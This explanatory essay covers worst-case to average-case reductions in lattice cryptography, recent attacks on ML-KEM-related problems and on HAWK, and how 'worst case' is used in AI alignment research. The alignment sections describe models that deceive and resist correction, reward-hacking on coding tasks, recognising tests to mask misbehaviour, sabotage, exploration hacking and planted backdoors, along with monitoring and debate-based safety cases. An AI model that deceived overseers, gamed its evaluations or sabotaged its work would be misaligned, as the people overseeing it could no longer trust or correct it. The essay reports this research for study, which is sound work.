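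A bad choice of ring can ruin the scheme. If the ring uses $x^n - 1$ instead of $x^n + 1$, then 1 is a root of the polynomial for every modulus. Substituting x = 1 in a sample gives b(1) = a(1)s(1) + e(1), where e(1) is still small because it is the sum of the error's coefficients. An attacker can therefore distinguish samples from random pairs by trying all q possible values of s(1). The same attack fails at the root 33 of $x^4 + 1$ modulo 97, where the small error $1 - x^2$ becomes 76.

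### The theorems for rings and modules

An ideal is a set of ring elements that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. The coefficient vectors of its members form an ideal lattice. For example, if an ideal lattice in $\mathbb Z[x]/(x^4+1)$ contains (5, 2, 7, 3), it must also contain (−3, 5, 2, 7), which is the same element multiplied by x. Fukshansky and colleagues note that most lattices have only two symmetries, multiplication by 1 and by −1. An ideal lattice in $\mathbb Z[x]/(x^n+1)$ has at least 2n, because multiplying by any power of x preserves both the lattice and all lengths.

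Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev proved the main theorem for Ring-LWE in *On Ideal Lattices and Learning with Errors over Rings* (2010). Suppose the errors have width αq in each coefficient. Then any efficient algorithm that distinguishes Ring-LWE samples from random pairs gives an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates SVP within a factor of about n/α on every ideal lattice of the ring. Leaving aside logarithms and some technical conditions on the errors, the factor and the minimum error width match those in Regev's theorem. The theorem covers cyclotomic rings, including $\mathbb Z[x]/(x^n+1)$ when n is a power of two.

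The first part of the proof adapts Regev's loop of narrowing Gaussian samples. The second part uses the roots described above to turn a distinguisher into a solver. The secret has only q possible values at one root, so we can guess it there, much as we guessed one entry of the secret for plain LWE. Symmetries of the ring permute the roots, which extends the method to the others. The original proof needs a prime q that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2n, so that all n roots exist. ML-KEM's modulus of 3,329 doesn't meet this condition, because it leaves remainder 257 when divided by 512, but later work largely removed the condition.

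Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé proved the corresponding theorem for modules in *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for Module Lattices* (2015). A module lattice of rank k consists of lists of k ring elements and is closed under addition and multiplication by the ring. An efficient algorithm for Module-LWE gives an efficient quantum algorithm that solves SIVP within a factor of about N/α on every module lattice of that rank. The theorem applies only if the errors have a width of at least about 2√N in each coefficient, and ML-KEM's errors are far too small for it to apply here either.

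The smaller worst-case class can make a problem easier, and for ideal lattices there is a short proof that it does. Let V be the volume of a cell of the lattice, which we can compute from any basis, and let v be a shortest nonzero vector. The vectors $v, xv, \dots, x^{n-1}v$ all have the same length and are linearly independent. They generate a lattice inside the original one, so its cell has volume at least V. But n vectors of length ‖v‖ can't span a cell larger than $\|v\|^n$. Together with Minkowski's upper bound on $\lambda_1$, this gives

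$$V^{1/n} \le \lambda_1 \le \sqrt n\,V^{1/n}.$$

Knowing the volume is therefore enough to solve GapSVP on these lattices within a factor of √n. For general lattices, cryptographers rely on GapSVP being hard even at a factor of n. The Ring-LWE theorem avoids this trivial case by reducing from the problem of finding a short vector. The volume argument fails in module lattices of rank 2 or more, because the multiples of v span only part of the space.

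### Quantum algorithms for ideal lattices

Short vectors also turned out to be easier to find in ideal lattices, at least for quantum computers. *A quantum algorithm for computing the unit group*, by Eisenträger, Hallgren and colleagues, gave an efficient quantum method for finding the units of a number field, which are the elements of its ring of integers whose inverses are also in that ring. In $\mathbb Z[x]/(x^4+1)$, for example, $1 + x + x^2$ is a unit because its product with $1 - x^2 + x^3$ is 1. In 2014, researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ disclosed that they had abandoned Soliloquy, their own encryption scheme, after finding a similar quantum attack.

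By 2017, Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski had extended the approach to every ideal in cyclotomic rings, under some number-theoretic assumptions. Their method has three main steps:

1. Replace the ideal by a related one that consists of all multiples of a single element g.
2. Find such a g with a quantum computer. It is usually enormous.
3. Multiply g by a unit to make it as short as possible. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so this becomes a closest vector problem in a lattice formed by the logarithms of the units.

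For cyclotomic rings, an explicit good basis of the logarithmic lattice is known, so rounding works well. This gives a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that finds a vector within a factor of roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ of the shortest. On general lattices, polynomial-time algorithms reach only a factor slightly below $2^n$.

This didn't break Ring-LWE. A factor of $2^{\sqrt n}$ is much too large to contradict the theorem's hardness assumption, and even an algorithm with a polynomial factor might not help an attacker. The theorem turns a Ring-LWE solver into an algorithm for ideal lattices, and nobody knows a reduction in the other direction. The lattice that an attacker builds from Ring-LWE samples has rank at least 2, so no single element g generates it. Ideal lattices could therefore be easy even if Ring-LWE is hard, and the theorem would then be true but guarantee nothing. Langlois and Stehlé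 proved converse reductions for modules, so an efficient algorithm for the worst-case module problems would also give an attack on Module-LWE.

The NIST forum thread *S-unit attacks* discussed a claimed classical algorithm that finds nearly shortest vectors in ideal lattices of power-of-two rings and runs in time about $e^{\sqrt n}$. One participant warned that the algorithm could affect the choice among five finalists, including Kyber and Dilithium. Other lattice researchers disputed the heuristic estimates behind the claim. NIST later standardized Kyber and Dilithium, which use modules of rank 2 or more.

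### The quantum algorithm for module lattices

Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 30, 2026 works for higher ranks. It solves certain problems on module lattices over power-of-two rings, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. CIRG gives its running time as

$$n^{\operatorname{poly}(k)\log n},$$

ignoring polynomial factors. For a fixed rank this is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Earlier attacks that ignore the structure take time exponential in nk.

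Ignoring all constants, an attack with running time $n^{\log_2 n}$ would take $2^{81}$ steps for n = 512 and $2^{100}$ for n = 1,024. Doubling the degree would therefore add 19 bits of security here, whereas against an exponential attack it would double the number of bits. Going from 128 to 256 bits would mean raising n from about 2,500 to 65,536. Taken literally, the assumption in the worst-case theorem survives, since $n^{\log n}$ is not polynomial, but designers wanted problems that need exponential time.

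The first reactions overstated the result. Aaronson (2026) wrote *Now It Can Be Told* before the paper was out, and concluded from its title that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", although he expected the algorithm to be impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson points out that the algorithm's complexity is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. He then thought the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone could improve this.

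ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the signature standard derived from Dilithium, reach their higher security levels by raising the rank k, with the degree n fixed at 256. The new algorithm scales well in n and badly in k. ML-KEM-512 is a single parameter set, and we can extend it to an infinite family in two ways. If the rank stays at 2 and the degree grows, the family has a quasi-polynomial quantum attack. If the degree stays at 256 and the rank grows, the algorithm's exponent grows as a polynomial in the rank, and the asymptotic speedup doesn't apply. FN-DSA, the other lattice signature scheme that NIST chose, goes from degree 512 to 1,024 at its higher level, which is the direction that favours the attack. Ryan recommends reassessing the strength of all three.

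At today's parameter sizes, the attack's constants determine whether it is practical. CIRG, helped by AI models, optimized the attack and estimated how many operations it would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible. The new attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026). CIRG expects improvements soon, but it is not yet known whether they will reduce the number of operations needed for real parameters.

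Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic has somewhat less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the two standards but still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. On December 2, the US National Security Agency asked operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which started rumours that all encryption was broken. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) cites a joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI said the agency was referring to separate discoveries.

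### Classical attacks from the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

In November, structured lattice problems also became slightly easier for ordinary computers, at least asymptotically. On October 26, OpenAI had refuted the exponential-time hypothesis with an algorithm that counts the solutions of a logical formula in subexponential time. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, applied a theorem from this line of work to Ring-LWE. ChatGPT wrote the paper with extensive prompting from Smart.

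The attack expresses a Ring-LWE sample as a network of small true-or-false constraints and counts the ways to satisfy them all. In the simplest case, the secret's coefficients are 0 or 1, the modulus is a power of two, and each error is equally likely to be any of W consecutive integers.

1. Reduce the whole sample modulo a smaller power of two, $2^r$. For errors of −1, 0 or 1, we have W = 3 and r = 4 is enough, so the attack keeps only the last four bits of every number. The chance that a wrong secret also fits is at most $2^{-n}$.
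2. Encode the multiplication and the limits on the errors as a network with on the order of nr connections.
3. Contract the network, which means eliminating its variables one group at a time. For E connections, the theorem gives a time of $2^{O(E/\sqrt{\log E})}$.

The result is subexponential in n as long as the errors are small enough. Structure matters in the second step because multiplication in the ring has an encoding whose size is proportional to n. A general matrix has n² independent entries, and writing each of them into the network would make it about n times larger, which would eliminate the gain.

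The gain is tiny. With n = 512 and r = 4, the network has about 2,048 connections, ignoring constant factors, and the square root of that number's logarithm is only 3.3. The solver also saves work only on extremely large inputs. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Szeider also checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses a slightly weaker, but still subexponential, bound. Smart's paper likewise rules out a practical attack.

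In the same wave of work, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves at the end of October, according to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Elliptic-curve groups have the same random self-reduction as the powers of 2 modulo 11, but that reduction doesn't help against an algorithm that makes every instance easier.

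Plain LWE has slightly subexponential algorithms as well. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes LWE samples from random pairs in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$, using only slightly more than n samples. If the modulus is polynomial in n, the errors must be smaller than any fixed power of n, which is well below Regev's minimum of 2√n. Errors that grow as a power of n require a modulus larger than any polynomial. The analysis assumes independent random vectors, so it doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

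### HAWK

The attack on HAWK in July 2026 was much closer to practice. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates in the third round of NIST's competition for additional signature schemes, though nobody had deployed it. Its security depended on the module lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker knows that two lattices are the same up to a rotation and has to find the rotation.

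For example, the vectors (3, 2) and (4, 3) form a basis for the lattice of whole-number vectors in the plane. Suppose someone keeps this basis secret and publishes only the squared lengths of its vectors, 13 and 25, and their inner product, 18. These numbers describe the lattice up to a rotation without revealing any coordinates. To recover the secret, an attacker can look for combinations of the basis vectors that have length 1. Three times the first vector minus twice the second works, because its squared length is 9 · 13 − 12 · 18 + 4 · 25 = 1. This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 uses the same idea in 1,024 dimensions, with pairs of elements of the ring $\mathbb Z[x]/(x^{512}+1)$ in place of pairs of numbers.

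HAWK did have a narrow worst-case theorem. *Hawk* (Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues, 2022) gave a worst-case to average-case reduction for module lattice isomorphism, which covers recovery of the secret key for certain parameter choices. The reduction re-randomizes the description of a lattice, so a random description is as hard as the worst description of the same lattice. It resembles the self-reduction for discrete logarithms within one group. It does not connect HAWK to GapSVP or SIVP on arbitrary lattices, or even on arbitrary module lattices. Security against forgery relied on a new assumption that seeing many short vectors doesn't help an attacker find another.

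Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of the lattice could recover the key by finding a short vector in about half the original dimension. They didn't know how to find such a symmetry. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a suitable one in about 60 hours of largely autonomous work. The Hacker News reported these estimates of the cost of recovering a key:

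| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a test target for attackers | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

The released program recovers a working HAWK-256 key in under four hours, on average, on a 96-core server. The attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical against the two larger versions. But the HAWK team confirmed that the block size needed for lattice reduction had roughly halved, and withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the parameters or moving to higher-rank modules would have restored its security but made it uncompetitive.

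The attack exploits a symmetry of the lattice itself, which is the same however a user describes the lattice. A theorem showing that all descriptions are equally hard therefore gives no protection against it. Random keys were still as hard to break as the hardest keys, but all of them were easier to break than the designers had thought.

### How much structure to allow

A reduction can only transfer hardness from a class of lattices to random instances, so its value depends on the class it starts from. For power-of-two rings, these classes are nested. For example, in $\mathbb Z[x]/(x^{256}+1)$, the powers of $y = x^4$ generate a smaller ring in which $y^{64} = -1$, so every module lattice of rank 4 over the larger ring is also a module lattice of rank 16 over the smaller one. Each step to a smaller ring enlarges the class, until at degree 1 it includes all lattices. The larger the class,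 the safer it is to assume that its worst case is hard.

Lowering the degree n also enlarges the matrix, which contains N²/n random numbers in dimension N. In dimension 1,024, that means 4,096 numbers for degree 256, 16,384 for degree 64 and about a million for plain LWE. HAWK's designers faced a similar drawback when they considered higher-rank modules.

Anthropic's results on unstructured lattices are a reason to prefer plain LWE where its larger keys are practical, although FrodoKEM's parameters also fall outside Regev's theorem. CIRG recommends that users of the current standards continue the transition, choose the highest security level their application can support, and combine schemes that depend on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardize more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a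 backup for ML-KEM.

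## What "worst case" means in alignment research

In lattice cryptography, an algorithm solves a problem in the worst case if it solves every instance. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, use the phrase more loosely. Some look for training methods that would work in every situation they can't rule out. Others prefer to find and fix failures in existing systems. A few use the phrase for a different topic. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, for example, is about preventing especially bad outcomes, whatever their cause.

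### Designing for every situation not ruled out

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposals for preventing this depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out. He rejects a method if he can tell any plausible story, however unlikely, in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI. He also rejects methods that would make an AI uncompetitive, since developers would be tempted not to use them.

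*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applied this standard to a model trained to report honestly. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the video. So the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

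The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people know the right answer. At least two very different reporters would get all of these right:

- The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, so it reports hidden tampering.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it repeats that person's mistakes.

Christiano and his co-authors thought that training might well produce the direct translator. They rejected the method anyway, because nothing ruled out the human simulator. They describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes training methods and a breaker looks for a case where each one fails. The game continued as follows:

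1. The builder has one person operate the vault and record what really happened, including tricks that an observer would miss. The breaker replies with a reporter that draws the best conclusions anyone could reach from the video using human concepts.
2. The builder adds AI assistants that teach people new science, so that they can label harder cases. The breaker replies that ordinary training might acquire knowledge far more cheaply than the assistants can explain it, which would make the method uncompetitive.
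3. The builder searches for the most accurate model of the world that people could adopt as their own. The breaker replies that this model might have no concept of a diamond.

Soon afterwards, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, their organization, the Alignment Research Center, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case but noted that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

The breaker's story has to be plausible. Christiano once imagined a model that simulates the world atom by atom, but dropped the idea because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He kept a milder version, in which the model's concepts are alien to us.

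Christiano and his co-authors fear that a method could work on human-level AI but fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. They also expect the worst case to be easier to study in some ways. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than measuring how a real network behaves, and toy examples are enough. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He didn't expect a proof of safety even if such a method were found. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would yield no big insights and only empirical work would matter.

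### Reasons to assume the worst

A natural objection to a story like the human simulator is that it's far-fetched. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, points out that the right response to it depends on why someone is assuming the worst, and that researchers often mix up the reasons.

One reason to consider the worst case is that a misaligned AI would be optimizing against us. If it proposes plans and ten people check them for hidden dangers, it will probably find a plan whose danger they miss, even if such plans are rare, because it is searching for them. Blocking some of its options achieves little if others remain.

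Another reason is that most of the possibilities are bad. Shlegeris admits to having confused this with the first reason until the day before writing the essay. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its error and isn't aimed at producing dangerous models. If half the models it might find are aligned, there is a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk therefore depends on how common the bad models are, whereas an adversary could pick a bad option even if it were the only one.

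A third reason is generality. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this is usually false, but a cipher that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. Christiano's requirement is mostly motivated by generality.

Shlegeris also describes a reason based on where effort helps most. If the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances, a small advance raises that chance about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it likely should work on better ones.

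*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) bases its case for worst-case thinking on rare failures. A system with an excellent average score can still make a few extreme errors, and alignment researchers have no base rates for estimating how often these will occur. The paper calls on developers to search for such errors deliberately and design them out. This is a milder demand than Christiano's, because reducing the risk of rare failures still involves asking how likely they are.

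### Learning from the systems that exist

In a comment on Christiano's essay, a reader contrasted his standard with "typical-case" alignment. A typical-case researcher also looks hard for ways a method could fail, but is satisfied if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. In practice, researchers who favour this approach aim higher than that. They disagree with Christiano mainly about where confidence should come from.

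Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, April 2025) argues that nobody will understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict whether a training method will work. Bowman proposes relying on many largely independent ways of detecting failure, including examining a model's internal computations, provoking it with hostile prompts and monitoring it after release. When one gives a warning, the developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. Anthropic had already done this on a small scale with Claude 3.7, after tests of partly trained versions showed the model cheating on coding tasks. The changes that followed partly fixed the problem.

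If six independent tests each missed 30% of misaligned models, only about 0.07% would get past all six. But tests are rarely fully independent, and a model that understands them may look for a weakness they share. Repeating the cycle also selects for models that pass the tests without being aligned. Bowman acknowledges both problems, and says the approach "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". He expects its assumptions to start failing once AI systems reason much better than people.

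*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity into separate, understandable features. The researchers measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, but found it hard to tell how much an improvement in that score mattered. They learned more by testing the features on practical tasks, such as building classifiers that still work on unfamiliar data, and found that the features mostly didn't help.

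Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the network's internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts. This method would fail Christiano's requirement, because nothing guarantees that it would work on a differently organized network, but it repaired a safety test that had stopped working. The example also supports the worst-case side, since the model's perfect score had been misleading.

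Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports broader progress. At Anthropic, one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour in the model under test and another judges the result. By this measure, the models released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those released in May, and fairly simple changes to the training data accounted for much of the improvement. Leike's best guess is that the models' ability to recognise tests explains only a small part of it. He thinks people need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, and that they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves.

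In January 2026, Leike conceded that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. By the end of that year, AI systems had found the new lattice theorems described above, with proofs that a computer could check. No such checker exists for judgments about which line of safety research is sound, and Leike reports little progress on training models for hard tasks of that kind.

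Working on a real system can also reveal problems that a thought experiment misses. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses a six-month study of whether Claude Opus 4 could sabotage its developer. The study drew on information from hundreds of people, identified nine representative routes to catastrophic harm, and exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had overlooked. Not everyone is persuaded by good results so far that the methods will last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, another Anthropic researcher considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still regards the problem as open.

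### One reporter, three worst cases

Part of the dispute comes from people using "worst case" to mean different things. For the reporter in the diamond example, it could refer to the input, the model or the world.

For a single trained reporter, the worst case is the input on which it does worst. A reporter that is fooled by one plan in a million is very accurate on randomly chosen plans. But if the vault's AI compares ten million plans, about ten of them will fool the reporter, and the AI may well prefer one of those, because a faked video can look better than any real outcome. The reporter's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it will be right about the plan the AI carries out.

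Before training, the developers don't know which reporter they will get. The worst model that training might produce is the human simulator, which scores as well as the direct translator on questions that people can answer. Shlegeris's point about gradient descent applies here, since training doesn't optimize for a dishonest reporter. If nine runs in ten produced the direct translator, the chance of failure would be 10%. Repeating the training wouldn't lower this chance unless the developers could tell the two reporters apart, and they can't do that using questions whose answers they know. Bowman's approach depends on other tests, such as examining the model's internal computations, to reveal the difference.

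One kind of worst case is the worst way the world might be, which depends on facts that no one has chosen. Capable predictors might naturally have a concept of "diamond" that is easy to translate into words, or they might represent the vault in terms that match no human concept. Repeating the training doesn't average over these possibilities, because the same one is true every time. The probabilities we assign to them express our ignorance of which is true. Experiments on existing models can reduce that ignorance, though later models may be different.

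Christiano's requirement combines all three. The same training method must work in every world not ruled out, and every model it might produce must avoid egregious misalignment on every input. In Bowman's approach, developers can change the method after they see how it fails, so the method can differ between worlds. This is easier to achieve, but it works only if the developers notice their mistakes and survive them.

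### When good averages are enough

In 2021 Christiano also described a setting in which a good average is sufficient. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can collect new data and retrain the system before it does serious damage. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of order

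$$\rho k\sqrt T.$$

Ignoring constant factors, if ρ = 1 and k = 10, for example, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be so large that the bound would be useless.

In this argument, the loss from a decision is how much worse it is than the one an aligned system would have made, assuming aligned behaviour from then on. If the training objective measures these losses correctly, standard theorems about learning from a stream of data imply that gradient descent keeps their total over T decisions to order √T. The theorems require the loss to be a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters. This isn't true of neural networks, but Christiano expected them to behave similarly.

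When stakes are low, failures on rare inputs are tolerable, and retraining lets the system adapt when conditions change. Neither helps with the human simulator. If the training signal comes from people's judgments, the human simulator gets a perfect score however often it is retrained, and the harm can build up through many small decisions that nobody understands. The developers still need a better way to judge answers.

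Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to supply one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The argument has four parts:

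1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

In the last step, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, because they can't tell where the judge goes wrong. Their argument combines an average-case limit on how often errors occur with a worst-case assumption about the harm each one does. The system is then safe if successful sabotage takes more bad actions than the system can get away with in one run.

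A low average error rate alone doesn't rule out sabotage. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a system with the same average could make ten errors in one run out of ten and none in the rest, so it could commit sabotage in a tenth of its runs. Resetting the data centre keeps errors from building up across runs but doesn't stop them from clustering within a run.

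Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support the argument. The biggest gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reward and strengthen them. Nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. Even after successful training, the system may give wrong answers in a fraction ε′ of cases. This adds a loss of order ρε′T, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision doesn't shrink to zero. In high-stakes uses, the last two steps fail because developers can't wait until after a mistake to retrain. Buhl and colleagues still see a use for the argument, since early systems under tight restrictions might do the research needed to make later, more dangerous ones safe.

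### How the two fields differ

Worst-case hardness means that every efficient algorithm fails on some lattice. Christiano hopes for the opposite in alignment, a method that succeeds in every situation. He is like a codebreaker who wants one algorithm that solves every instance.

| | Lattice cryptography | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Who is trying to solve the problem? | The attacker | The researchers themselves |
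| Is hardness wanted or feared? | Wanted | Feared |
| Who picks the distribution? | The designer, who decides how to draw keys | Partly the developer, but also users, attackers and the AI itself |
| What does "worst case" do? | Makes the assumption weaker | Makes the demand stronger |

Shlegeris draws a different comparison with cryptography. Cipher designers also make a worst-case demand of their work, since a cipher has to withstand every efficient attacker. That demand resembles Christiano's, but the lattice theorems concern the hardness of the problem on which the cipher's security depends.

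The fields also differ in precision. Christiano notes that a theorist's bad case might be a particular graph, with every connection listed, while his are stories about the world that nobody could specify completely. He compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions. *A perspective on AI safety* suggests starting from regularities already observed in large models, such as performance improving steadily with scale, and stating them as explicit average-case or worst-case assumptions.

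## Whether the lattice theorems settle the dispute in alignment

Christiano wants alignment methods that work in every situation he can't rule out, while Bowman and others prefer to find and fix failures in the systems they have. Ajtai's theorem suggests a way to reconcile them. A reconstruction of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For lattices, we can turn any algorithm that succeeds on random instances into one that succeeds on every instance.
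2. Alignment problems resemble lattice problems in the respects that make this possible.
3. Therefore, we can turn a method that works in typical cases into one that works in the worst case, and the two kinds of research need not compete.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center's 2026 agenda, describes part of the center's work as "an attempt to transform worst-case MSP instances into average-case ones", where MSP is a principle for estimating how neural networks behave. This resembles a worst-case to average-case reduction, but the agenda presents it as an unfinished research idea and doesn't derive it from the lattice theorems.

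Premise 1 is true, although the random instances belong to a different problem and the answers lose accuracy. Cryptographers mostly use its contrapositive, inferring that random instances are hard because nobody can solve the worst case. Alignment researchers would use the premise directly, taking the models they already have, which behave well on most inputs, and building a system that behaves well on all of them. Whether they can do this depends on premise 2.

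### What the proofs need

A reduction begins by randomizing the instance it has to solve. The lattice proofs do this by sampling noise and taking it modulo the lattice. For the reporter that answers questions about the diamond in the vault, we would need a procedure that turns one plan for the vault into several random-looking plans, such that the true answers about these determine the true answer about the original. There is no obvious way to do this. We can't add two plans together, and knowing whether the diamond survives one plan tells us little about whether it survives an unrelated one. We can easily reword the question or change a detail of the plan, but the result stays close to the original, and a reporter that is wrong about one plan may well be wrong about similar ones.

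The disguised instances must also follow a distribution on which the solver works. Cryptographers choose this distribution when they decide how to draw keys. AI developers choose the training data, but *Learning Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that a well-trained model may still act unsafely if its inputs shift or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt. A good disguise would prevent this problem, because the model would see only random inputs that the adversary didn't choose.

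Without a disguise, developers would need a distribution that already covers every case. In theory, the universal distribution does this. It gives each string a probability of roughly $2^{-k}$, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. *Take over my project* cites a theorem that an algorithm's average-case performance on this distribution equals its worst-case performance. The theorem holds because a short program can search for the algorithm's worst input of a given length, so that input has a substantial probability. But no program can compute the universal distribution, so developers can't draw training data from it.

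Next, the reduction has to convert the solver's answers into an answer to the original question, and it can use a much weaker solver if it can check those answers. This is why Ajtai's reduction tolerates a solver that usually fails, while Lipton's reduction for permanents doesn't. As with SIS, the answers to some alignment problems are easy to check. For example, a computer can check a formal proof even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy. An answer to the question about the diamond is much harder to check, which is why the developers wanted a reporter.

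Finally, the losses have to be tolerable. Regev's theorem loses a factor of about $n^{1.5}$ with his encryption parameters, but it is still useful because the looser lattice problem also seems to be hard. A similar loss might leave a safety guarantee too weak to be useful. With n = 1,000, a reduction that multiplied a failure rate of one in a billion uses by $n^{1.5}$ would raise it to about one in 32,000.

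### A model that we can correct on every input

There are problems for which the whole argument works. Suppose the inputs are lists of four numbers modulo 7 and the right answer is a linear function, such as

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3 + 2x_4 \pmod 7.$$

A trained model gives the wrong answer on 1% of the 2,401 possible inputs, or 24 of them, and we don't know which. To find f(x), we draw a random input r, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract. If both answers are right, the result is right too, because

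$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

For example, let x = (1, 2, 3, 4). The right answer is 0, but suppose the model says 4. If we draw r = (5, 1, 6, 2), then x + r is (6, 3, 2, 6). The model correctly answers 1 for both x + r and r, and subtracting gives the right answer for x, 1 − 1 = 0.

Each of the two questions is uniformly random on its own, so the model gets each wrong with probability 1%. So for every x, including the 24 inputs on which the model itself always fails, the chance that it gets at least one question wrong is at most 2%. If we repeat this five times and take the most common result, the chance of an error drops below one in 10,000.

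It doesn't matter where the errors are, because even an attacker who planted all 24 and then chose x can't predict r. But the model has to be a fixed function. If it stored the first question, it could detect the pair and change its second answer to make the difference wrong.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the same idea against backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model. In their example, the US tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent tax returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its maker can get any return approved by making a secret change to a detail, such as abbreviating part of the address.

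Goldwasser and others argued in an earlier paper that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment* (December 2025), notes that other researchers have since found technical problems with that paper. The new defence would work whether or not the paper's result holds, because it queries the suspect model on random inputs and combines the answers, without trying to detect a backdoor.

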